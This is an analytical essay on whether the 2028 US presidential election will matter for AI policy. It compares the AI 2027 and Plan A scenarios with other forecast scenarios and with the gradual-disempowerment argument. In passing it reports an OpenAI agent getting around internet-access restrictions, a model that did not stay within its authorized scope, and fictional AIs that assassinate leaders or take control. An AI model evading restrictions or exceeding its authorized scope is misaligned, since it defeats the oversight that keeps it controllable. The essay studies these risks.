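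Several features of the plan would make that harder. Each country can destroy the other's AI computing power if the deal breaks down, which the AI Futures Project calls mutually assured compute destruction. A president who withdrew would risk American data centers as well as Chinese ones. The plan also gives voters a financial reason to support the deal. By the mid-2030s only 8% of Americans are in paid work, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, while the economy roughly doubles each year. The government shares the proceeds through a "citizen's dividend", which in Alexander's account starts at $25,000 per person in 2033 and reaches $1.6 million in 2035. People who depended on a payment that large would probably be wary of a candidate who put it at risk.

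*Plan A by AI 2040* describes some risk that, despite the payment, the parties would split over the deal's cap on the number of robots each country can build, with Democrats wanting a strict cap to protect jobs and Republicans a loose one to create wealth. The reviewer expects Americans to demand something like a robot cap before 2031, earlier than the plan provides for one, and expects China's government to face less pressure of that kind. The possible party split is one of the few places where anyone discussing Plan A describes two parties offering voters different AI policies, though it concerns a detail of the deal and comes after 2028.

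The plan relies on AI for the rest of the political will it needs in the 2030s. The AI Futures Project hopes that trustworthy AI forecasters will advise voters, politicians and the media, and convince them that good policies will go well. Alexander calls this the project's "excuse", and it is the weakest part of the plan where elections are concerned. Reliable forecasters might well help voters choose better, but they arrive after the deal, too late to help anyone choose the president who has to make it.

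Around 2040, once researchers are very sure that the AIs are aligned, the governments hand them what Alexander calls the "sovereignty layer", which includes control of nuclear weapons. Elections would still decide which president runs day-to-day policy, but the winner could no longer start a nuclear war or stage a coup if the AIs objected.

### The plans it competes with

The AI Futures Project contrasts Plan A with Plans B, C, D and S, which it describes as the main ways America could respond, or fail to respond, to superintelligence. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the six authors, had already used the letters A to D in an October 2025 essay, *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, in which Plan A assumes the most political will and Plan D the least. In his Plan B, the American government protects its companies' lead and can spend one to three years of it on safety, but has no strong agreement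 with China. In Plan C, the government does little, and the leading company spends its own lead of a few months on safety. In Plan D, that company doesn't take the danger very seriously, and a small group of worried employees does what it can.

If the letters keep roughly these meanings in AI 2040, Plan B needs a willing president, while Plans C and D can happen without a decision by any elected official. Plan D, in which the race goes on, is also the path AI 2040 rates most likely, at 25 to 50% according to Timewell. The 2028 election might therefore matter more for moving the country from Plan D to Plan B than for reaching Plan A. A president can try to protect a lead without Xi's consent, and a candidate can promise to do so without sounding soft on China.

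Plan S is a nearly complete pause of unspecified length. All major nations ban AI research, and it becomes as taboo among computer scientists as human cloning is among biologists. *Plan A by AI 2040* considers this less politically stable than Plan A, because the economy would grow much more slowly and there would be no comparable dividend to share out. The reviewer also expects the ban to need intrusive surveillance, since it would be hard to tell legitimate research from forbidden research. Plan S is easier to explain in a campaign, but harder to sustain through several elections, because voters would have to keep choosing restrictions whose main benefit is preventing a disaster, without getting richer every year as they would under Plan A.

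### Assuming the right president

A writer who wants a scenario to end well can choose a president who makes that possible. A reader of Astral Codex Ten objected that the premise that America makes only good decisions is so far-fetched that the plan's smaller problems don't matter. The news site Semafor likened the report to a fairy tale in which leaders set politics aside.

The authors concede the premise but defend the exercise. Kokotajlo told Semafor that the aim was analysis more than persuasion. The AI Futures Project recommends that governments carry out the plan and doesn't predict that they will, but it presents the plan's effects as predictions. This is a reasonable way to test a policy, because if a plan would fail even under a wise president, there is little point in finding such a president. In *Plan A*, a follow-up post on further research, Larsen (2026) adds that nobody has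 publicly worked through a rival plan in nearly as much depth, and he invites others to write competing scenarios.

Those predictions do not cover the election, because it comes before the deal. Plan A predicts what a deal would do to the economy in 2035, without predicting that Americans will elect someone who would sign it.

A second reply, from Alexander, doesn't depend on the voters. He invokes Milton Friedman's view that real political change happens only in a crisis, and that whoever has a plausible plan ready at that point will shape what follows. On this view, it hardly matters that no candidate is running on Plan A, as long as the president's advisers have heard of it when the panic starts. The group is acting on this theory of elite persuasion. Timewell reports that it published proposals for domestic regulation in August 2026 and a one-page policy summary in September, and that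 Kokotajlo testified before a Senate subcommittee on 30 September. Vice President Vance read the group's earlier scenario, AI 2027, as Axios' *First look* (2026) notes. A commenter in the *AI 2040 Plan A thread* doubted that the new text would persuade politicians, because so much of it is too strange for them.

*Plan A by AI 2040* is the most favorable of the reviews on this point. It calls the plan much more realistic than most people think, and expects the American government to become mostly open to it as AI leads politicians to make more thoughtful decisions. The reviewer has low confidence in these predictions and thinks the change would come only just in time. Even this optimism depends on events educating whoever is in power, which is a reason to think the plan could survive either election result.

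### What changed since AI 2027

Plan A differs most clearly from AI 2027 in the order of events. In AI 2027 the treaty with China comes before the vote and helps the Vice President win, whereas in Plan A the agreement comes the year after, so the winner can't campaign on it. Human leaders rather than AIs negotiate the agreement, and inspectors verify it. Plan A also spreads the technology among dozens of companies instead of merging the American ones.

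In both scenarios, AI dominates the campaign, Congress does little that matters, and the president deals with China personally. Public anxiety gets a better response in Plan A, but partly because the authors decided that America would choose well.

The deal's later date is weak evidence that the AI Futures Project now thinks more highly of voters. AI 2027 set its crisis in October 2027, while Plan A puts the fully automated research that its deal prevents in 2030. Moving the crisis back a couple of years is enough by itself to put the decision after the November 2028 election. If the alarms came a year earlier than Plan A supposes, the sitting president would face them, and the vote could again come after the main decision.

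## Scenarios in which elections continue but decide little

In Plan A, the winner of the 2028 election takes office with the main decision still to make. In other writers' scenarios, Americans keep voting, but the results have less and less effect on AI. Elections take place and the votes are counted honestly, yet voters lose influence because officials stop needing them or because companies can block what voters ask for. In the Race ending of AI 2027, an extreme case, officials keep their posts while an AI makes the decisions.

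All the events in these scenarios are fictional.

### A campaign about AI that changes little

L Rudolf L's *A history of the future 2025-2040* (2025) specifies the parties' AI policies in 2028, which AI 2027 and Plan A mostly don't. By then AI writes nearly all software and can do much office work. Companies have slowed hiring but rarely fire anyone, so AI is "still not biting voters".

The Democrats are split between centrist technocrats and economic populists who attack AI, and the populists seem to be winning. Their main proposal is a law requiring a human "in the loop" in many company and government functions. Critics point out that people would be paid to rubber-stamp the AI's work. Defenders reply that this is the purpose, because the law would spread income until the country can afford a basic income. The Republicans call it a jobs program for Democratic voters. They win the presidency,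 helped by a strong economy.

Voters in this election can influence one question, which is whether the law should reserve jobs for people. The candidates disagree about it, voters can understand the disagreement, and the matter is still open on election day. The European Union passes a milder version of the law that year, which gives some idea of what a Democratic government might have done. But the election result may only delay the policy. Rudolf describes the leading American plan of the early 2030s as a mix of jobs reserved for humans by regulation and perhaps, eventually, a basic income.

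Larger decisions about AI don't depend on the election result. In 2028, the outgoing Trump administration subsidizes chip factories so that America can make all its own chips by 2033, and the country reaches that goal about a year late. In 2029, the new administration drops an attempt to build an American competitor to ASML, the Dutch company that makes the machines needed for the most advanced chips. The aim is to save money and get European help on security. A Democratic president might have done the same.

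The 2032 election matters more, because it gives the winners a mandate for a specific policy. In the months before it, robots directly replace about 100,000 American workers. The Republicans narrowly keep the White House after promising the PROSPER Act, which they pass in 2033. The act bars robot makers from selling services directly to consumers. Instead, ordinary people with a license for their area can take out a government loan, buy ten plumbing robots and run a local plumbing business. A few well-connected families in each area then capture most of the licenses.

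Voters in 2032 therefore influence who earns money from the robots, but they don't decide whether to build them. Rudolf attributes the build-out to a consensus among politicians, billionaires and senior advisers that America must beat China. They plan to keep the country calm, which the PROSPER Act helps to do, and otherwise let the robot industry grow as fast as it can.

### Ten endings and one passing mention

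*Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), from the Centre for Future Generations, describes five futures with two endings each. Nine of the ten endings run past November 2028, but none describes the presidential election. The ending called Decentralised Mayhem comes closest, with a "newly elected president" who promises to stamp out AI-based crime. By then, the United States, the European Union and China have already banned the open release of the largest models, but the ban comes too late to have much effect because dangerous models are already on the internet and nobody can recall them.

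One striking omission is in the Arms Race scenario, which does not describe how the presidential candidates respond to a crisis over Taiwan. In July 2028, China proposes a pause in military AI, and the United States refuses because it could not verify one. A month later, China either invades Taiwan or blockades it. The blockade leads to a nuclear standoff, which ends when the American president agrees to pause some military AI programs. The presidential campaign would already be under way when the crisis begins, and it is hard to believe that the candidates would say nothing about it.

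In the Take-off scenario, the leading American company releases Pantheon in November 2028. Pantheon is an AI that could replace nearly anyone who works remotely. The president has asked for the release because he worries about how much power the company is accumulating. The company's chief executive resists until Pantheon persuades him. Özcan and colleagues do not mention the presidential election that month.

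In the Diplomacy scenario, the most safety-conscious American company announces in February 2029 that it can no longer make its newest model safe to release. It asks the US and Chinese governments to ban more powerful models, including those that companies use only internally. The US president's advisers disagree about whether AI or China is the greater threat. He settles on a compromise with China in which both countries restrict public releases but continue their own research.

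A president who took office in January 2029 would have been in the job for only a few weeks. Özcan and colleagues write about "the President" throughout, as if the same person were still in office. But the advisers are so divided that another president could easily have sided with the other faction. The 2028 election might therefore have decided whether America sought a full ban, a plausible influence that Özcan and colleagues never point out.

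Özcan and colleagues probably weren't thinking about the electoral calendar. In another ending, a "newly inaugurated" president meets the head of an AI company in July 2031, though no inauguration is due between January 2029 and January 2033. A death or resignation could explain this, but the story includes neither. They arrange the five futures by how fast AI improves and how few organizations control it. The references that the Centre for Future Generations singles out cover computing trends, hardware, social effects and the risks of AI models. The missing elections are therefore weak evidence of whether elections would matter.

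The ending called Silicon Blackmail is an exception because it makes an explicit claim about elections. By mid-2027, three American companies control about 85% of the world market for advanced AI. When the European Union tries to tighten its data protection rules, the companies threaten to withdraw from Europe, and the EU backs down. In 2028, several American states propose audits of the AI used in hiring and lending. The companies threaten to stop operating in those states and offer to expand in friendlier ones. Their lobbyists tell Congress that strict regulation could cause disruptions that would be "politically catastrophic for any administration".

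The word "any" means the threat works on whoever wins. By 2029 in Silicon Blackmail, elections still take place and the opposition can speak freely, but politicians avoid laws that might provoke the companies. The threat works only because politicians fear the voters. An administration that didn't have to worry about the next election could accept a few months of disruption. Voters therefore still have power, but they find it hard to use against the companies.

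In the Take-off scenario's Loss of Control ending, AIs assassinate dozens of political and business leaders in early 2032, and countries hold emergency elections. The new leaders all have the same policy, which is to build robot infrastructure as fast as possible.

In a contrasting story by the think tank New Consensus, a new president matters a great deal, as one would expect in a story about a government leading a national recovery. It opens in May 2029, when President Kate Park has just finished the most remarkable first 100 days in history. She campaigned during the worst economic crisis since the Great Depression, after the AI bubble burst and AI systems replaced millions of workers.

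| Scenario | Does the 2028 presidential election appear? | Who wins? | Does a decision about AI depend on it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *A history of the future 2025-2040* | Yes | The Republicans | Yes, whether to require humans in many jobs, at least for a few years |
| The Plateau (Özcan and colleagues) | In passing, in one of two endings | An unnamed president | No. The ban on large open models comes first |
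| Big AI (Özcan and colleagues) | No | Not stated | In Silicon Blackmail, the companies can pressure any winner |
| Diplomacy (Özcan and colleagues) | No, though one ending has a "newly elected" president in 2030 | Not stated | Possibly. The president makes a deal with China in early 2029 |
| Arms Race (Özcan and colleagues) | No | Not stated | Not discussed, though the Taiwan crisis begins during the campaign |
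| Take-off (Özcan and colleagues) | No | Not stated | Not discussed, though Pantheon comes out in the same month |
| New Consensus | Yes | Kate Park | The winner leads the response to a crash that began with AI |

### Why votes could lose their force

The idea that elections could continue but stop mattering depends on an argument about why governments listen to people. Versions of this argument are called *gradual disempowerment*, the title of a 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, and the *intelligence curse*, a term Rudolf uses in his scenario. Applied to voting, the argument has four steps.

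1. Governments listen to citizens partly because they need them to pay taxes, do the country's work and serve in its armed forces.
2. AI and robots could eventually provide the income, the work and the military force.
3. A government that no longer needs its citizens has less reason to do what they want.
4. A vote has force only if people act on the result. Today officials, soldiers and workers can refuse to cooperate with a leader who ignores it, but machines would obey whoever controls them.

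If all four are right, counting votes honestly is no longer enough to give voters power, because a government that disregards them faces few consequences.

The first step has good historical support. The United States lowered its voting age from 21 to 18 in 1971, during the Vietnam War, after years of campaigning with the slogan "old enough to fight, old enough to vote". But governments also listen because the law requires it, because rival politicians want their jobs, and because many officials believe they should. The argument works only if these other reasons are weak without the one it relies on.

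The third step borrows from the *resource curse*, the tendency of governments funded by oil or minerals to neglect their people. Rudolf calls the intelligence curse similar but stronger. Norway is the usual counterexample. It had been a democracy for decades when it found large oil fields in 1969, and it has remained one, which suggests that established institutions can withstand a windfall. However, Norway still needs Norwegians to staff its hospitals, police and army, and a country with enough capable robots might not need its citizens for this work.

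Rudolf describes how officials might think as governments stop depending on their people. Around 2030, American and Chinese security officials worry less about an engineered pandemic than they otherwise would, because the economy and the military are increasingly robotic and the regime could survive the deaths of most of its population. By the late 2030s, powerful Americans begin to feel that their position no longer depends on the public. By 2040, governments would struggle to spend more than 1% of their resources on people. Like foreign aid, this spending has the moral support of many people, but no powerful group has an interest in defending it.

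Even so, in the same scenario most Americans are reasonably well off in 2040. In 2036, atrocities in Venezuela cause public outrage, and the US president responds by overthrowing its government. North Korea, by contrast, lets much of its population starve. China's Communist Party then commits to preserving at least a billion Han Chinese at a decent standard of living. These governments have similar technology and need their citizens about equally little, so the citizens' loss of leverage can't explain why their treatment differs so much.

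When a reader asked what prevented the worst outcomes, Rudolf pointed to how elites see themselves. American leaders in the story see themselves as lovers of freedom, and Chinese leaders want their civilization to continue. He cited Christopher Brown's history *Moral Capital*, which on his reading argues that early British opposition to slavery owed more to Britons' image of themselves as a liberal people than to concern for the enslaved. This offers some reassurance about how people would be treated but very little about voting, because people who rely on their rulers' conscience for safety have no way to insist on anything.

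### Hadshar's version

Rose Hadshar, who works at the research organization Forethought, makes the same argument about a country much like the present United States. In an interview recorded in December 2025, she told Qureshi that the ability to work gives ordinary people leverage that nobody can confiscate. A government can lock a person up, but it can't take the person's labor and use it elsewhere. If AI can do everything of economic value, she argued, most people will lose the leverage they get from being able to withhold their work.

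Hadshar adds that anyone who wants to run Amazon, invade a country or stage a coup currently has to persuade thousands of people to help, which limits how outrageous the project can be. AI would remove this limit. It would also make money more powerful, because a billionaire who wants more workers today has to find, persuade and organize them, while running more copies of an AI only requires more computing power.

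Qureshi sums up Hadshar's view by suggesting that the biggest political question may be whether elections continue to matter, rather than who wins them. She then asks Hadshar why a democracy would take away the vote without a dictator forcing it to, since people campaigned for decades to win it and losing it would cause outrage.

In Hadshar's scenario, Americans keep voting, but small groups within the parties choose the candidates with the help of biased AI systems run by large technology companies. The resulting candidates approve of what those companies do. Almost nobody has a job, so the election is about government payments, and the candidate with the best offer wins. Voters are content because they are getting richer. A few oligarchs decide foreign policy, choose what to invest in, and influence what people believe, including whether AIs deserve rights.

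In Hadshar's scenario, elections still decide how much money people receive, and the parties compete hard over it, but voters have lost their say over everything else. Elections in Rudolf's scenario are similar, since the Republicans of 2032 offer a share in the robot economy while the build-out continues. A country could therefore have close, honest, high-turnout elections that greatly affect household income but give voters no influence over AI.

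Hadshar's scenario requires more than job losses, however. Unemployed voters could still support a candidate who promised to break up the AI companies, and ambitious politicians would have good reason to promise it. To rule this out, she has to assume that the companies can keep such candidates off the ballot. That assumption fits American presidential politics poorly. Millions of primary voters have chosen the nominees since the 1970s, and in 2016 Republican primary voters chose Trump over the objections of much of the party's leadership. Biased AI could influence primary voters too, but that claim about persuasion needs its own evidence.

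### Retired voters

Retired people are the best counterexample to the argument. Most do no paid work and none will be drafted, yet they are among the most powerful voters in America. In 2005, President George W. Bush proposed letting workers put part of their Social Security taxes into private accounts. He had just won re-election, and his party controlled both houses of Congress. Neither house voted on the plan, even though Bush had promised that people aged 55 and over would keep their existing benefits.

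Politicians fear retired Americans even though retirees no longer work, because older people vote at higher rates than younger ones and two parties compete for their votes. Legal rights and party competition therefore seem to give people political power that doesn't depend on their labor, and people put out of work by AI could keep their power in the same way.

A reader of Rudolf's scenario liked the idea of governments promising not to discard people who contribute nothing to the economy, but thought dictatorships needed it more, because one person, one vote keeps power with the public in a democracy. The reader also suggested that well-behaved AIs might enforce a constitution better than the average president.

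The usual reply is that retired people get their leverage from everyone else. Younger workers support pensions because they have parents and expect to retire themselves. Retired people also own property and pay taxes, and the soldiers and officials who would have to enforce a decision to ignore them are their children and neighbors. Retired people have therefore never had to rely on the vote alone, so comparing them with a country in which nobody has leverage is misleading.

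This answers part of the objection by showing that nobody has tested whether the vote can survive without another source of power behind it. But it doesn't show that the vote would fail, because parties compete when politicians want office. As long as the loser leaves and the winner gains real authority, each party has a reason to offer voters what they want, whether or not those voters work. The weak point is the assumption that losers leave. Today they leave partly because the people who carry out their orders would stop obeying if they stayed. If machines carried out the orders, the handover would depend on the machines' design and who controlled them.

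Retired people also show the limits of a vote without other leverage. They are very good at defending their pensions and health insurance, and they notice immediately if anyone changes these specific benefits. They have no comparable record of steering foreign policy or industrial strategy as a group. If everyone were in their position, voters would probably keep firm control over their payments but have much less control over AI, much as Hadshar expects.

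### How much could change by November 2028

Replacing workers could cause very little of this loss before the 2028 election. The federal government gets roughly four-fifths of its revenue from individual income taxes and payroll taxes, so it depends heavily on people having jobs. It also has large debts. Axios' *Everything converges in 2028* (2026) cites government projections of about $43 trillion in gross national debt, with interest payments consuming nearly 15% of tax revenue. A government in that position can't be indifferent to its taxpayers. The armed forces also consist of people. Even in Rudolf's scenario, where AIs are superhuman at mathematics by 2028, America doesn't have millions of robot soldiers until 2034.

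Most of the scenarios also put the replacement of workers later. *A 2032 takeoff story* labels 2028 to 2030 the "1% AI Economy", which implies that people still do nearly all the work. In Rudolf's scenario, OpenAI delivers about 15,000 household robots in 2029. Companies worldwide ship 40 million humanoid robots in 2033, enough to do the work of about 80 million people, and in 2035 they ship enough to do the work of 1.1 billion. Özcan and colleagues include a much faster case, in which AI performs 40% of the cognitive work in the American economy by 2029 and people do the rest.

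Progress could be faster than any of these. One reader told Rudolf that superintelligence would probably follow within a year of the AI he describes for 2027 and 2028. The same discussion includes an estimate that it might take only another year or two to build a robot economy that can grow about as fast as grass. On that schedule, human labor could lose most of its value around 2030, after the election but well within the next president's term.

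Hadshar's expectations fit this timing. She told Qureshi that she wouldn't be very concerned about extreme concentrations of power if AI stayed as capable as it was then. When she discusses how journalists and the Supreme Court will get their information, she looks 10 or 20 years ahead. She also thinks that AI tools could help ordinary people coordinate, and that the majority might become more powerful while it still has leverage.

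The pressure in Silicon Blackmail could arrive sooner, because companies can threaten a government once they supply something the economy can't do without, even if they haven't replaced the public. In that ending, the threats are already working by late 2028. But the scenario assumes that three companies have almost the whole market and that open models face tight restrictions. A threat to leave a state is much weaker if businesses can switch to another supplier within weeks.

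Politicians might also start to discount voters early because they foresee a time when they won't need them. In Rudolf's scenario, the more forward-looking politicians privately realize by 2027 that an AI-powered country would not suffer if its population collapsed. This is unlikely to affect candidates in 2028, who still have to win an election. Axios expects anti-AI candidates in both parties that year, which suggests that politicians will still think voters are worth courting.

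In 2028, voters will probably still have nearly all their present leverage, but the president they elect could be in office when it starts to disappear. If the argument is right, this is a reason to take the election more seriously. The reader who wanted a promise to protect economically unproductive people thought it would be easier to get now than later, and suggested a constitutional amendment for the United States. An amendment normally needs the approval of two-thirds of both houses of Congress and three-quarters of the states, and the president has no formal role. The congressional and state elections held on the same day would therefore matter more for such a guarantee than the presidential one.

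## Whether the decisive steps come before the vote

Voters could still have all their leverage in November 2028 but find that someone has already made the decision they cared about. AI 2027 puts its main decisions before election day and Plan A puts the largest one after it, although several of the same people wrote both. They revised their forecasts three times in 2026, each time predicting that powerful AI would arrive sooner.

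### The electoral calendar

The first states hold their primaries early in 2028, and many more vote on Super Tuesday in March. The parties usually hold their conventions in July or August. Americans vote on 7 November, the new Congress meets on 3 January 2029, and the new president takes office on 20 January. Until then the outgoing president keeps every power of the office.

Candidates have to choose their positions well before the general election. In the last cycle, New Hampshire closed its primary ballot to new candidates in October 2023, more than a year ahead. Voters may take longer to learn their choices, since Axios expects the direction of both parties to remain unclear until early or mid-2028.

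If the decisive steps come in 2027, President Trump and the Congress elected on 3 November 2026 will be in charge. Two days after that election, the research nonprofit METR published the evidence that persuaded many forecasters to expect those steps in 2027. The midterms dominated the news that week, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026).

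A decision can stay open after AI reaches a technical milestone. A company could build an AI that outperforms its researchers and then refuse to use it, or a government could forbid its use. The more relevant date is the "point of no return", which *Quickly, There's No Time*, by the blogger thezvi, defines as the time when human decisions can no longer change the outcome. Nobody forecasts that date with much precision, so the technical milestones have to serve as a rough guide.

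### How the forecasts moved in 2026

The AI Futures Project tracks three milestones. An *automated coder* is an AI so useful that the leading company would rather dismiss its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. A *superhuman AI researcher* is good enough that the company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. A *top-expert-dominating AI* is better than the best human experts at almost every task and could automate all white-collar work.

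| Forecast published | Milestone | Expected date |
|---|---|---|
| 2 April 2026 | Automated coder | Kokotajlo mid-2028, Lifland mid-2030 |
| 16 August 2026 | Automated coder | Kokotajlo November 2027, Halstead January 2029, Lifland January 2030 |
| 10 November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Probably in 2027, according to all the authors |
| 10 November 2026 | Top-expert-dominating AI | 35–65% chance before 2028 |

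The dates for the automated coder are medians. The August and November forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows down.

In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead moved the first of these dates forward by more than a year. They had concluded that the length of the coding tasks AI can complete was doubling about every four months, instead of every five and a half. Kokotajlo had also come to think that an automated coder would need to manage tasks that take a person one year, rather than three.

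In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) added a method based on *uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at the leading companies. Kokotajlo estimated that the uplift was 2, that the amount above 1 doubled every five months, and that an automated coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. The amount above 1 would therefore grow from 1 to 19 in about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. This simple calculation gives May 2028, six months before the election.

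The result depends heavily on the starting uplift, which nobody knows well. A METR study found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, though METR thought its figures were too low because the programmers who found AI most useful were less likely to take part. Anthropic's employees reported one of about 4. With Kokotajlo's other numbers unchanged, a starting uplift of 4 would put the automated coder in September 2027, before the election, and one of 1.2 would put it in May 2029, after it.

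The November revision followed METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Four METR researchers spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. They found that the company's scores on an index of benchmarks had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and attributed most of it to AI.

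Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI was making Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI. Three months earlier, the chance of a speedup that large by November was less than 4% under even the most aggressive version of their model. They then extrapolated in several ways and got dates for the superhuman researcher ranging from February 2027 to mid-2028. All of these dates fall before the election, and most fall before the first primary.

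These dates are uncertain. They rest largely on evidence from one company, and METR discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check how strong it is. Forecasters' estimates have also shifted sharply. In August, Lifland's 80% range for the automated coder ran from June 2027 to October 2070. By November, he thought a harder milestone would probably arrive within fourteen months.

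Others changed their forecasts less. thezvi agrees that progress is speeding up but puts the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 below 50%, and thinks it is unlikely but realistically possible that humanity will pass the point of no return that year. Mother Jones reports that most people in the AI safety community expect the extreme dangers to arrive in a few years rather than a few months.

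The Forecasting Research Institute's panel expects AGI much later. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a median date of 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. Both figures assume that AGI arrives before 2100 and use a demanding definition that covers every mainly non-physical occupation. The panel answered in April and May, before METR's report, and the institute has since noted that its median expert seems to be substantially underestimating progress. But even if the panel's medians are ten years too late, AGI would still come after the 2028 and 2032 elections.

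### Stretching the calendar of AI 2027

AI 2027 appeared in April 2025 and puts superintelligence in April 2028, 36 months later. If events follow the same path at a constant 90% of that pace, superintelligence takes 36 ÷ 0.9 = 40 months and arrives in August 2028. At 75%, it takes 48 months and arrives in April 2029. Election day is 43 months after publication, so a pace of 36 ÷ 43, or about 84%, would bring superintelligence at about election day.

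These dates come from arithmetic and are not forecasts by Lifland and Kokotajlo. In February, their *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) put progress at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and in July they added that 75% looked closer. The August update gave a range of 70–90%. Stretching the timeline in the same way also delays the scenario's other events.

| Event (all fictional) | In AI 2027 | At 90% | At 75% | At 65% |
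|---|---|---|---|---|
| Committee votes on whether to slow down | Oct 2027 | Jan 2028 | Aug 2028 | Feb 2029 |
| President chooses to race China | Feb 2028 | Jun 2028 | Jan 2029 | Aug 2029 |
| Superintelligence | Apr 2028 | Aug 2028 | Apr 2029 | Nov 2029 |
| Treaty with China | Jul 2028 | Nov 2028 | Aug 2029 | Apr 2030 |

At 75% of the pace in AI 2027, the committee vote would come in August 2028, in the middle of the campaign. The whistleblower's leak would reach voters at about the same time, and the Vice President would have to say whether he supported shutting Agent-4 down. The President's choice between racing and making a deal would come in January 2029, when the winner takes office. The treaty that rescues the Vice President's candidacy in AI 2027 would come nine months after the election, so he could easily lose, and his opponent could then decide whether to race.

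For any pace between about 70% and 84%, the committee votes before the election and superintelligence arrives after it. Most of the August range falls in that band. The election would then come after the public had learned of the danger but before the most capable system existed, which is probably the best time for voters to have influence. The Race ending leaves voters less time, because its probable last month of human control moves from December 2027 to about November 2028 at 75% of the pace.

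Real progress is unlikely to slow down evenly. Lifland and Kokotajlo expect slower growth in computing power and in the number of human researchers, which would delay the later events more than the earlier ones. AI that speeds up research would do the opposite. By November, Lifland and colleagues judged that this speedup was five months ahead of AI 2027, even though most other measures had been behind. If the rest of the story also came five months early, the committee would vote in May 2027 and superintelligence would arrive that November, before the first primary. On the August reading, superintelligence would arrive after the election.

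### The 74 days after the vote

The outgoing president stays in office for 74 days after the election. Americans tolerate this gap because, in most policy areas, little can happen in ten weeks that a successor can't undo.

In AI 2027, a fictional AI called Safer-3 makes algorithmic progress 200 times faster than normal in February 2028. At that rate, the 74 days between the election and the inauguration would bring about 40 years of ordinary algorithmic progress. Most of what a president-elect learned about the state of AI in November could be out of date by the time they took office.

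The figure of 40 years doesn't account for diminishing returns, since researchers usually make the easier discoveries first. Testing each idea also takes computing power, which the multiplier doesn't supply. AI Futures Project notes that a multiplier above about 25 requires AI with better judgment than any human about which experiments to run, and calls its estimates highly uncertain. In August, Lifland and colleagues changed their model to reflect that a company has to train a new AI before it benefits from a better algorithm. This change makes very fast takeoffs less likely and matters a lot over a period as short as ten weeks.

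Much smaller multipliers would still cause difficulties. At Safer-1's multiplier of 20, the gap equals four years of progress, or one presidential term. At the 1.7 that the group inferred from METR's report, it equals about four months, which a new administration could probably manage.

In the story, the winner belongs to the administration already in power, so the handover hardly matters. It would matter much more if the opposition won at a time of very fast progress, because the administration that voters had just rejected would stay in office during the equivalent of several years of research.

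### If change takes decades

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reject the idea that everything important will happen within a few months. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which took decades to transform society. They distinguish between inventing a method, developing useful products, and adopting them. Factory owners could buy electric motors long before they learned to reorganize their buildings and work around them, and productivity didn't rise much until they did.

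Narayanan and Kapoor expect the later stages to limit the pace of AI no matter how quickly the methods improve. Companies have to change how they work, regulators and insurers want evidence, and people are slow to trust a machine where mistakes can kill. They also think that greater capability alone does not make an AI powerful, because people decide what it may control. They therefore want policies that make society resilient to a wide range of harms and that governments can adjust as they learn.

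If they are right, several presidential elections will fall within the transition, and none will be the last chance to act. The 2028 election would still affect AI policy, as elections affect energy or medical policy. A bad choice would do harm, but voters could correct it in 2032. The Forecasting Research Institute's dates support the same conclusion, since five presidential elections, including the one in 2028, take place before 2047.

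METR's findings are weaker evidence against this view than they might seem, because METR measured progress on well-specified tasks inside one AI company, where hardly any of the obstacles to adoption apply. Anthropic could double its pace while hospitals and courts changed no faster than before. But AI 2027 doesn't depend on hospitals changing, because its decisive step is the use of AI within the company that built it, which a committee of ten people can approve in an afternoon. The disagreement is about whether an AI that does research very well can then acquire power over the outside world before institutions notice and respond.

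The two camps tried to narrow this disagreement in *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They agreed that AI will be a normal technology until someone builds a strong form of AGI, and that such an AGI would not be normal if it were built and deployed in the near future. They also agreed that a secret intelligence explosion would be bad and that governments should watch for one. So even someone who accepts the slow view has reason to ask the 2028 candidates what they would do if the fast view turned out to be right.

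### Whether the pauses of 2026 change the timing

Some companies deliberately slowed down in 2026, although all the fast forecasts assume that nobody does. OpenAI reported in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it had paused part of its training for two weeks and put off its largest planned run until 28 August. In September, after one of its agents got around restrictions on internet access, it announced a wider pause for its most capable models. Reuters reported later that month that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which did not reliably stay within its authorized scope in tests. Anthropic also suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks.

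These interruptions lasted weeks, while the forecasts moved by years. On the 90% calendar above, superintelligence comes three months before the election, so it would take several pauses of this length to push it past election day. The companies also kept working. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive called for the industry to slow down. METR was then in the middle of its study, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. The Indian Express reported that Anthropic finished training one unreleased model in August or September and a more recent one in September or October.

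Shelving a release does even less to delay the decisive steps, because the company can keep using the model for its own research. It also leaves voters knowing less about what AI can do. According to KSL, METR said that Anthropic's public risk report from August understated how much the company's progress was accelerating. Voters who relied on that report in an election would also have had an outdated picture of that progress.

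A longer pause could change the timing. Lifland and colleagues want one across the whole industry, followed by an international agreement. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call for a voluntary slowdown, while Trump and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disagreed with it. If a superhuman researcher would otherwise arrive in mid-2027, a pause would have to last about sixteen months to delay it past the election. Officials and executives would have to agree to the pause well before the 2028 vote, so voters in that election couldn't start it, but they could decide whether it continued. That choice would be simple enough for a campaign, with one candidate promising to end the pause and another promising to extend it.

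### Influence before election day

Voters could influence the decisive steps even if those steps come before the election, because officials who fear losing in 2028 might change course in 2027. The whole House of Representatives and a third of the Senate are up for election on the same day as the presidential vote.

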